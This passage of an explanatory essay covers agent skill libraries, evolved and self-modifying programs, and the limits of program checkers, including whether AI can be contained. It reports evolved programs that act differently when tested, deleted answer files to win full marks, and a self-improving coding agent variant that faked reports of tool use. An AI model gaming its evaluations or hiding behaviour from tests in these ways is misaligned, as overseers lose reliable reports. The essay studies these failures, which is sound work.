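The first term, r_task, is the executor's success rate on every task in the group except the first, which comes before any skill exists. The other terms reward valid edits, good content as judged by another language model, and a library that is short compared with the records the curator has read. A skill that only restates how the executor solved one task earns little reward, because r_task depends on success in later tasks.

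The main test was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. With the small open model Qwen3-8B in both roles, the success rate was 47.9 percent without skills, 53.1 percent with an untrained curator and 61.2 percent with a trained one. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, as an untrained curator gave only 50.7 percent. Training the curator on random groups of tasks instead of related ones lowered the success rate to 57.3 percent. These figures average three runs, and the trained curator's results varied by several points between runs.

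Early in training, the curator mostly added skills, but later it increasingly revised existing ones. By the end, the executor was using skills in every test task, drawing on a larger share of the library but using fewer skills at a time. This fits the idea that the skills themselves were helping. The test also suits a library well, since ALFWorld has only six types of task and the same procedures recur. The executor needed fewer steps per task, but that measure leaves out the curator's work and the three days of training on 16 processors.

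*Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) did control for the amount of computation used. Its system, EvoLib, stores skills and short lessons about past mistakes, and merges similar entries into more general ones. It scores its own solutions without access to the correct answers, by writing tests for code or taking a vote on mathematical answers.

EvoLib makes several attempts at a problem and uses the scores to decide which entries to favour. For a new skill, it calculates

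gain = log(average score of attempts containing the skill) − log(average score of all attempts)

If all attempts average 0.5 and those containing the skill average 0.75, the gain is log 1.5, or about 0.41. A second measure, future gain, compares attempts with an old entry in the prompt to attempts without it. A skill's weight is its highest gain on any problem plus its average future gain. One lucky success can therefore bring a skill into use, but if the skill doesn't help afterwards, its average future gain falls and EvoLib chooses it less often.

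GPT-4o solved 29.7 percent of 148 hard programming tasks in a single attempt. Making many attempts and keeping the one with the best estimated score raised this to 37.2 percent, and EvoLib reached 40.8 percent for the same cost. EvoLib also came first on competition mathematics, with 77.4 percent compared with 74.2, but only tied with the best library-free method on a second set of programming problems.

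Xu and colleagues also tested a version of EvoLib with a separate library for each problem, much like the ablation of LEGO-Prover. This time the separate libraries did worse than the shared one, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Both versions go through the programming tasks several times and could improve simply by returning to the same problem, so the gap comes from sharing between problems. This is the best evidence here that a language model can benefit from a library it wrote itself, although the gain over plain repeated attempts is only a few points.

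| | When it writes entries | Feedback | Where it applies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO-Prover | during attempts | proof checker | all problems |
| SkillsBench, self-written | before any attempt | none required | same task |
| MUSE-Autoskill | after a success | a successful run | same task |
| SkillOS | after every attempt | its own judgement, plus real results in training | later tasks of similar types |
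| EvoLib | after every attempt | its own tests and votes | all problems |

Good feedback on solutions is not enough to ensure reuse. LEGO-Prover had the most reliable feedback, a proof checker, but it checked only whether a lemma was true, and a true lemma can still be useless for every other problem. SkillOS and EvoLib both measure whether an entry improves later attempts, and both revise or merge stored entries. They also used newer methods and different tasks, so their results may have other explanations. Ordinary software projects face a similar problem in deciding which new code to admit.

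### Choosing from a large collection

Most of these experiments give the agent the right skills, but outside a laboratory it has to find them. Li and colleagues counted about two million entries in public and partner collections, including some duplicates across sources, and rated their quality at an average of 6.2 out of 12.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) made SkillsBench harder in stages, using a collection of 34,198 real skills. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's results on 84 tasks.

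| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, which the agent may load or ignore | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| Five skills found by searching, with curated ones in the collection | 40.1% |
| Five skills found by searching, without curated ones in the collection | 38.4% |
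| None | 35.4% |

Most of the benefit disappeared before the agent had to search for skills. In the third row, it typically had only five skills to consider, but it loaded all the curated ones in 31 percent of runs, down from 49 percent without the distractions. An agent decides whether to open a skill mainly from its name and a short description, which may not be enough to judge how useful the contents are.

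Performance fell further when agents had to search for skills. The best search method let the agent try several queries and inspect the results, and its top five choices included 65.5 percent of the curated skills on average. A single search found 47 percent. When Liu and colleagues removed the curated skills from the collection, Claude loaded a skill in only 16 percent of runs. With the remaining skills, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower than with no skills. Differences that small could be chance, but unhelpful instructions can waste an agent's time.

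The curated skills may also inflate the highest scores in the table. Liu and colleagues argue that these skills fit the tasks too closely, despite the benchmark's rules. For one flood task, the three skills together supply the data source, the web address for the flood thresholds and code for counting the days, which is nearly the whole solution. General skills written for other purposes will rarely match a task that well.

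Adapting the skills can recover part of the loss. Liu and colleagues had the agent explore the task first, then rewrite the skills it had found to fit the task. This helped when the agent had found relevant skills, but much less when it had not. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark without curated skills, searching for skills and rewriting them raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7 to 65.5 percent. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, as it did with LEGO-Prover, because the agent also works on the problem before its official attempt.

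## What have self-built programs done that nobody planned?

Programs that no person wrote have used other programs' code to copy themselves, passed tests without doing the work, and deleted the files that held the right answers. Some have done their task better than their designers thought possible. These surprises can be useful solutions, which do the intended task in an unexpected way; loopholes, which raise the score without doing the task; or side effects, which change something outside the task, such as a file or another program. The same event can be both a loophole and a side effect.

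### Parasites in Tierra

In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer for programs that copy themselves (Ray, 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). Its primitives are 32 machine instructions, such as adding 1 to a number or jumping to another part of the code. Ray wrote only the first program, the ancestor, which has 80 instructions. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory of that length and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then runs alongside the original.

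Tierra does not score its programs. All the programs share a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, and when it is about 80 percent full, the system starts deleting programs, mainly old ones and those that cause many errors. It also flips bits at random, so some copies differ from their parent. Programs that copy themselves quickly and reliably become more common, and this is the only selection pressure.

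The best-known surprise came from how these programs jump. The instruction set includes two no-ops, NOP-0 and NOP-1, which do nothing when run but can serve as labels. The ancestor labels the start of its copying code 1100 and its own end 1110. To use the copying code, it calls that code's label, and the system searches outwards through memory for the nearest match.

A single flipped bit can turn 1100 into 1110. The program then finds an "end" in the middle of its code, calculates its length as 45 instead of 80, and copies only its first 45 instructions. The shortened program has no copying code, so when it calls 1100, the search continues into the surrounding memory. If an intact program lies within a few hundred instructions, the short program uses that program's copying code to copy itself. Ray called it a parasite. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of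 a run, which would take less than an hour even on the laptop Ray used for development.

A parasite is shorter than its host, so it takes less time to copy. Resistant programs of 79 instructions then evolved, followed by a parasite of 51 instructions that got around their resistance. Hyper-parasites evolved later. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor time goes into copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction.

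Evolution also made the programs faster. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports a 5.75-fold improvement within a few hours. One method was loop unrolling, which human programmers also use. A loop that copies three instructions per pass instead of one checks only a third as often whether it has finished.

Ray had expected freely evolving programs to find ways to exploit one another, and Tierra's rules allowed this because a program could run another's code, though it could not overwrite another's memory. But he had not planned the particular forms. "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," he told the University of Delaware's *Messenger*. Even someone who knew all 32 instructions and every rule of the system would have had to run it to discover the 45-instruction parasite.

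### Satisfying the score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprises from evolving systems. Several come from Avida, a platform inspired by Tierra. Its programs are also made of machine-like instructions, and they get extra processor time for performing logical calculations. Experiments typically start from a short hand-written program that can only copy itself.

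The hardest calculation in one Avida experiment was deciding whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half of the populations evolved a program that could do it, each in a different way, using from 17 to 43 instructions. In two cases, an earlier mutation had halved the program's fitness, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded the mutated program.

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system paused, tested the mutant separately, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then rose again. The test always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs.

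Ofria then made the test inputs random. This helped, but some programs now performed the rewarded calculations only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could still gain speed afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking speeds in the real population and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors.

GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. It alters the faulty program and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In the list language from the first section, repeating TAIL until the list is empty would pass the same tests. Also testing that the output contains the same numbers as the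 input would close this loophole. In another project, where the scoring limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses no processor time.

Other cases in the collection follow the same pattern, with very different tasks.

| What evolved | What the score rewarded | What happened | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that follow a trail of food | covering the trail without stepping off it | one counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end, which it could not sense | useful solution |
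| Rules for forwarding the right input signal | correct outputs | the rules seemed too few to work, but made use of the order in which the system checked them | useful solution |
| Software for stopping an aircraft as it lands | low forces on aircraft and pilot | enormous forces overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and counted as zero | loophole |
| A player for five-in-a-row on an endless board | winning games | a move very far away made opposing programs run out of memory and crash | loophole and side effect |

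### Side effects

GenProg also caused the clearest side effect, in an experiment that scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. Many programs suddenly received perfect scores although they didn't work. One had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing. The deletion therefore also raised the scores of other programs, including ones that had changed nothing outside themselves.

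Some side effects don't raise the score. Evolved programs often fill up with code that does nothing, which researchers call bloat. Suppose each mutation changes one instruction at random. If a program has 10 instructions and needs all of them, every mutation changes a necessary instruction. If it also has 90 useless instructions, only one mutation in ten does. The longer program is no better at its task, but more of its children work, so long programs spread and the search slows down. Evolved mutation rates fall towards zero for much the same reason, as in the PushGP runs described earlier.

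In one Avida study, a mutation in the copying loop made some programs double in length. The loop normally copied one instruction and then checked whether it had reached the end. The mutation added a second copy instruction, so the loop checked only after every two. In a program with 51 instructions, the loop copies the last one as the first half of a pair, misses the end and starts again from the beginning. It next checks at the end after 102 instructions, when it has copied the program exactly twice. Nobody had designed a way for genomes to double, though something similar happens in biology.

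Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions by researchers who answered a call for such stories. The collection shows that these surprises happen in many kinds of systems, but not how often, because it doesn't include a count of the experiments in which nothing odd occurred. Lehman and colleagues judge from experience that a mismatch between the score and the intention is probably the most common surprise, but they leave it to later work to measure how often surprises occur.

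### Self-copying programs from random code

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) measured the rate of one kind of surprise. They ran an experiment 1,000 times to see whether self-copying programs would appear without a hand-written ancestor like Ray's. Their language, BFF, has ten instructions. Four move one of two heads, which point to places in memory, two add or subtract 1, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two mark the beginning and end of a loop. Each program starts as 64 random bytes, most of which do nothing when run because only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions.

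A run begins with 131,072 of these programs, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call a soup. In each round, the system joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as one 128-byte program, and splits it again. A step limit stops pairs that would run forever. Code and data share the same memory, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. The system does not score programs. The only selection pressure is competition for space, because a program that copies itself over its partner becomes two programs.

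In 40 percent of the runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. A typical one is a loop that copies a byte into its partner and then moves both heads.

The choice of primitives strongly affected whether self-copying programs appeared, even in languages that allowed them. In a version of the language Forth, a single instruction can already copy itself into the partner program, and self-copying programs took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. Self-copying programs are also possible in SUBLEQ, a Turing-complete language with only one instruction, but the shortest that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. None appeared by itself in either version, even after billions of executions, although a hand-written one spread quickly once they added it.

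Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise in BFF mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. Self-copying programs took over about as often without random mutation. In 1,000 runs of only 128 rounds, they took over 3 times, so self-copying programs present by chance at the start could not explain most takeovers.

In *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google team, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion. In earlier experiments, researchers had noticed self-copying programs only after the programs had taken over. Knierim and colleagues built a detector that recognises them directly, by running a program through five generations of copying with random partners and checking how much of it survives. They could then count how many programs each method had to test, on average, to find a self-copying one.

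| Source of programs | Programs tested per self-copying program |
|---|---|
| Programs modifying one another in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 treated as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two heads exactly one program's length apart. With suitably chosen random bytes, self-copying programs arise by chance faster than they do in the soup. This also held when Knierim and colleagues used the best choice of bytes and changed programs gradually, at about the rate seen in the soup. The programs still need to interact to spread, because they spread by overwriting other programs.

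The result makes self-copying programs less mysterious. If one random program in 29 million can copy itself, about one run in 220 will start with a self-copying program in its soup of 131,072, and each run then produces many more programs. These rates are specific to BFF, so they can't be used to estimate how often a different system will exploit a loophole.

### Proving an improvement or testing it

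The search procedures described so far mostly stay the same while the programs change. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can also rewrite its own search procedure, but only after proving that the change would increase expected utility, the average amount of whatever the designer set it to maximise (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026).

Such proofs are almost never available for the systems people build. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. The tool could help the agent or confuse its language model, depending on the model's training and the task, and no existing theory of language models can predict which will happen.

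The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore makes the change first and tests the result. It begins with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Its primitives are the Python language, these two tools and a language model whose weights stay fixed. The selection pressure is the score on a set of programming tasks. Each round goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores make an agent more likely to be picked, and having many children makes it less likely.
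2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at the tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of problems in real Python projects, up from 20.0 percent at the start. On the full Polyglot collection, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best agent reached 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that had guided the search, which suggests that part of the gain on those tasks came from choosing an agent that happened to suit them.

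The changes were useful, and a programmer could understand them. The first agent could only replace a whole file, so one of its descendants added a command that replaces a specific piece of text. Others made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one. The improvements also helped when Zhang and colleagues put a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best agent. It solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0 percent.

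As in Avida, the path to the best result included setbacks. Twice, an ancestor of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than its parent. Without an archive, the system had to continue from the latest working version each time, and it did worse. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform.

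A system that rewrites itself can also raise its score without doing the intended task. One variant did this when the goal was to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits and found no harmful behaviour. But they warn that if a score leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the problem worse with each generation.

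### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine works well for programming partly because rewriting an agent is itself programming. An agent that gets better at coding can also write better changes to its own code. Getting better at writing poetry doesn't give an agent this advantage. The procedure that decides what to improve is also hand-written for coding, and the system can't change it.

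In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put that procedure inside the program that the system may edit. A hyperagent has a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies the code. Both belong to the same program, so the meta agent can also rewrite itself. At the start, the task agent makes one call to a language model. The meta agent receives the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left, and may change any part of the code.

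Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on Polyglot and two tasks outside coding. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's performance during training. The table shows median scores from five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Initial hyperagent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | Best hyperagent |
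|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot coding | 0.084 | 0.307 | – | 0.267 |
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
| Robot reward design | 0.060 | 0.0 | 0.348 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review exaggerates the improvement, because the initial hyperagent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format, and a coin toss between "accept" and "reject" would be right half the time. The advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is not statistically significant in either task. Still, the hyperagents reached their scores without anyone adapting them to the task. When Zhang and colleagues kept the meta agent fixed, the median scores were only 0.0 in paper review and 0.213 in reward design.

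The system practised designing rewards that made a robot walk forward, but the final test was to design rewards that made the robot's body rise as high as possible. The hand-adapted system often produced rewards that made the robot stand tall. The hyperagents' rewards nearly always made it jump, which raises its body higher.

The more unusual results were changes to the improvement procedure. Hyperagents wrote code to track scores across generations and store notes for later rounds, though nobody had asked them to keep records. According to one note, generation 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but rejected too many, while generation 64 was more balanced. The note included a suggestion to combine them. According to another note, a later version overcorrected and accepted 94 percent of papers.

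These methods also helped with a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. A meta agent taken from the earlier tasks and kept fixed raised the score by 0.620 in 50 rounds. The original meta agent produced no gain, and transferring only the task agent produced a gain of 0.100. So the system had learned something general about improving agents, but the benefit was mostly a faster start. When the meta agent could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents reached 0.640 with the earlier experience and 0.610 without it, a difference that was not significant.

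*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that no existing study has confirmed some people's hope that such systems will improve faster and faster because each improvement makes the next one easier. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. In their main experiments, the hyperagents could not change how the system tested them or chose parents. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that when a preliminary experiment let them rewrite the rules for choosing parents, their rules beat random choice but not the hand-designed rules.

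The gains also depend on the language model. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a separate team tried to run hyperagents with three open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and got only empty or broken code changes. The team switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also had to fix the published software, which accidentally leaked the answer key. Zhang and colleagues state that their agents had no access to the test tasks, but it is unclear whether the leak affected any of the published scores.

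## Can the behaviour of a constructed program be known before it runs?

Ray wrote every rule of Tierra, but he discovered its parasites only by running it. A checker, a program that analyses another program's code to predict what it will do, might have found them sooner. Checkers work well on many programs, but in a Turing-complete language no checker can correctly predict the behaviour of every program, even just whether it ever finishes.

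### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program finishes on that input. In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can do this. The proof supposes that a perfect checker exists, then uses it to build a program that it gets wrong:

1. Suppose HALTS takes the code of any program and any input, always finishes, and always gives the right answer, "finishes" or "runs forever".
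2. Code is data, so a program can receive a program's code as its input, including its own.
3. Build a new program, CONTRARY, with HALTS as one of its parts. Given the code of a program P, CONTRARY uses HALTS to find out whether P finishes when its input is P's own code. If the answer is "finishes", CONTRARY goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", CONTRARY stops.
4. Run CONTRARY on its own code. If HALTS answers "finishes", CONTRARY loops forever. If HALTS answers "runs forever", CONTRARY stops. Both answers are wrong, so HALTS cannot exist.

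Improving HALTS doesn't help, because every version has a CONTRARY of its own.

The proof shows that no single checker can be right in every case, but it does not produce a program whose behaviour nobody can work out. If a checker always answers "runs forever", for example, its CONTRARY always stops, which is clear from the code. For any one program and input, either a checker that always answers "finishes" or one that always answers "runs forever" is right. "Undecidable" can therefore only describe a question about infinitely many cases, though a single case may still be very hard to work out.

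It is also easier to confirm that a program finishes than that it runs forever. If a program finishes, running it long enough will show this. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, explains why no procedure can confirm that a program runs forever in every case where it does. If one could, a checker could alternate between running that procedure and running the program itself. One of the two would eventually give the answer, which would solve the halting problem.

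### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs compute. A semantic property depends only on a program's results, not on how its text is written. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no checker can decide in every case which programs have it.

The proof turns the halting problem into a question about the property. Take the property "returns the second largest number of any list with at least two items", and suppose a checker could recognise it. To find out whether some program P finishes on an input x, write a new program with two parts:

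1. Run P on x and throw away the result.
2. Run SORT REVERSE TAIL HEAD on the list supplied by the user.

If P finishes on x, the new program finds the second largest number. If P runs forever, the new program never reaches its second part and returns nothing. Checking the new program would therefore show whether P finishes on x, without running either program. No checker can do that for every P and x, so no checker can always determine whether a program finds the second largest number.

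Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction. With a different second part, it works for any other semantic property that an endless loop lacks. For a property that an endless loop has, such as "never returns a negative number", the second part should be a program that lacks the property, and the checker's answers then mean the opposite.

| Question about a program | Can one checker answer it for every program? |
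|---|---|
| Does it sort every list correctly? | No, by Rice's theorem |
| Does it give the same results as another program? | No, by Rice's theorem |
| Does its text contain REPEAT-UNTIL? | Yes, by reading the text |
| Does it finish within 1,000 steps on [4, 9, 2]? | Yes, by running it for 1,000 steps |
| Does it ever delete a file? | No, by the same kind of reduction |

The last question is about an action, so Rice's theorem as stated here doesn't cover it. But the same contradiction arises if P cannot touch any files and another program runs P on x and then deletes a file.

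Both theorems apply only to Turing-complete languages. The five list primitives from the first section can produce at most 16 different lists from [4, 9, 2], so a loop still running after 16 passes must have repeated a list and will never stop. For "repeat REVERSE until the list is in ascending order", two passes are enough to show this, because they return the list to [4, 9, 2].

### Simple parts with unpredictable results

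The Collatz loop uses only primary-school arithmetic. It starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. It repeats this step until the number is 1. Starting from 5, the loop gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1 and goes as high as 9,232.

Every number that anyone has tried reaches 1, but nobody has proved that all numbers do. ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics by AI agents, lists a partial result from September 2026 by Lech Mazur, with a computer-checked proof. It shows that below any large enough limit, at least a fixed share of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 × ln(n) steps, which is about 145 steps for a number near a million. The operations are fully known, but their order depends on whether each new number is odd or even, and no one has found a pattern in that order that covers every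 starting number.

Even if the conjecture is false, running the loop may not show it. If a starting number led into a different cycle, we would find out when a number repeated. But if the numbers grew forever, we could not tell by running the loop that they would never come down. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, a program that checks the even numbers in order will eventually find a counterexample. Pérez-Acle describes such a program, which performs a forbidden action if it finds one. In a test, it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without performing the action, but this doesn't show whether it ever would.

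Busy beavers show how much can come out of even smaller programs. These are Turing machines, each with a fixed number of states and a tape of zeros to start with. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in front of it, writes a 0 or a 1, moves one place left or right, and enters a new state. The busy beaver is the machine that takes the most steps among those that eventually stop. For five states, it is this one, which starts in state A:

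| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | write 1, move right, stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

The table describes the machine completely, but gives no hint that it stops after exactly 47,176,870 steps. In effect, the machine repeats a rule much like Collatz's. It keeps returning to the left end of a block of n ones, with n = 0 at the start, and what happens next depends on the remainder when n is divided by 3:

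- If the remainder is 0, the next n is (5n + 18)/3.
- If the remainder is 1, the next n is (5n + 22)/3.
- If the remainder is 2, the machine soon stops.

The values of n are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. Only the last leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Nobody designed this rule into the machine, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989 while looking for machines that run for a long time.

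Let S(n) be the number of steps that the n-state busy beaver takes. If an n-state machine starts on a blank tape and is still running after S(n) steps, it will never stop. A procedure that computed S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, so no such procedure exists. Individual values can still be found. In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5), but *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration did so in 2024.

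There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. The number falls to 181,385,789 when duplicates are left out, such as machines that differ only in instructions they never reach. The collaboration wrote a series of programs called deciders, each of which recognises certain kinds of behaviour and leaves the remaining machines for the next. Thirteen machines were left at the end and needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, which is too many to run one by one. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the whole argument.

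With six states, the record is already too large to write in ordinary notation, and some machines pose open problems that Blanchard and colleagues expect to be mathematically hard. Larger machines can encode famous questions. One with 25 states stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and another with 744 states stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, is false.

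A machine with 748 states comes closest to being a program that nobody can verify. It stops only if Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains a contradiction. If the theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from the theory's own axioms. A proof could still start from stronger axioms.

### Predicting a limited run

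If a program is limited to T steps, a checker can always determine whether it will do something forbidden by running it in isolation until it reaches that limit. People would like a checker that can determine this sooner by reading the code.

The behaviour of some programs is easy to predict, but Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be both always right and much faster than running the program. The proof is a version of CONTRARY with a time limit of T steps. It builds a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the verdict is "permitted", the program performs the forbidden action, and otherwise it does nothing. The program therefore makes the verdict wrong whenever the checker finishes with time to spare. A checker that is always right must take at least T steps on this program, up to a constant factor. The argument adapts the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, which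 shows that computers can solve some problems in a given time that they can't solve in much less.

Pérez-Acle also built such programs against eight actual checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran each program for half the limit and one that searched its text for the forbidden operation, were always wrong.

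Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could determine what a program will do even with no limit on its running time. Once a machine's whole memory returns to an earlier state, the machine must repeat itself forever. But a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Most programs are much easier to judge than the worst case. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that only 1.6 percent ever performed the forbidden operation, and those that did usually performed it early. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones, a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent, and a 128-step test missed none.

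These figures may not apply to learning systems, which keep programs that score well rather than choosing them at random. This selection can favour programs that a test misjudges. In Avida, for instance, some programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs, although nobody had set out to defeat the test.

### Proving what can be proved

Many useful loops are easy to verify individually. "Repeat TAIL until one item remains" finishes on every list with at least one item, because each pass removes one item. Most proofs that a loop finishes rely on a quantity like the list's length, which keeps falling but can't fall forever. Nobody has found such a quantity for the Collatz loop, whose numbers go up as well as down.

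A checker for a Turing-complete language can automate such proofs if it is allowed to fail on one side. It accepts a program only if it can prove that the program is safe, and rejects all others, including some safe ones. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the core of an operating system, whose verifier works this way. (Designers can also restrict the language until every program finishes, which has costs of its own.)

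A one-sided checker, which never accepts an unsafe program, cannot accept every safe one. A program can run the checker on its own code and misbehave only if the checker accepts it. The checker must therefore reject the program, which then never misbehaves and so is safe. Such a program needn't be much longer than the checker. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, Pérez-Acle built such programs by adding fewer than 950 characters to each.

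How much a checker can confirm depends on the rule.

| Rule | Can a checker eventually confirm every violation? | Can it eventually confirm every program that complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Running a program can reveal that it has taken a forbidden action, and nothing it does later changes the fact that it broke the rule. But if a program hasn't yet given an answer, it may still give one. This also makes leaks hard to confirm. If a program publishes a report when given one secret and has so far published nothing when given another, it may be leaking information or it may just be slow. Rules are easier to check if a program can satisfy them by doing something visible, such as writing a log entry before it changes a file.

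Termination provers are programs that try to prove that other programs finish or that they don't, and they can also answer "unknown". The international competition SV-COMP compares them every year, and its scoring strongly discourages guessing.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", with a valid proof | +1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", without a valid proof | 0 |
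| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

With these scores, answering "terminates" is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 32/34, or about 94 percent.

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models the 2,328 C programs from the 2025 competition. They generated 20 answers for each program, drew ten at random, and recorded "unknown" unless all the definite answers among the ten agreed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third, behind a prover called PROTON. The voting helped weaker models much more, raising Qwen3-32B's score from 225 to 2,895, mainly by turning wrong answers into "unknown".

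The models were much worse at proving their answers. To support "does not terminate", a model had to describe a cycle of program states that an execution could follow forever. When GPT-5 correctly gave this answer, a separate tool accepted its proof only 41 percent of the time. For "terminates", the test required no proof. Either verdict from a language model is therefore a good guess that can be wrong, while a prover's verdict is meant to rest on an argument that covers every run. The models also did worse on longer programs. Newer models would probably do better, but a high success rate wouldn't make their answers proofs.

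Sultan and colleagues suggest a simpler kind of evidence, a formula that describes the inputs on which a program runs forever. For "repeat REVERSE until the list is in ascending order", the formula would be "neither the list nor its reverse is in ascending order". This is easier for a person to understand than a graph of program states.

### Can a checker contain an AI system?

Several researchers have applied these theorems to AI. The best-known argument is from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They describe a program that runs another program T on an input I and then harms people. It causes harm only if T finishes on I, so they correctly conclude that a checker that could always tell whether a program will cause harm would solve the halting problem.

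Alfonseca and colleagues make a less secure argument that no procedure can contain a superintelligent machine, meaning block it when it would cause harm and let it run otherwise. They assume that the machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its language includes an operation that harms people. But simulating a program doesn't require carrying out its actions. An interpreter with no access to the outside world can work through the steps of a program that deletes files without deleting any. The proof applies only if the machine actually performs whatever harmful operation the simulated program reaches.

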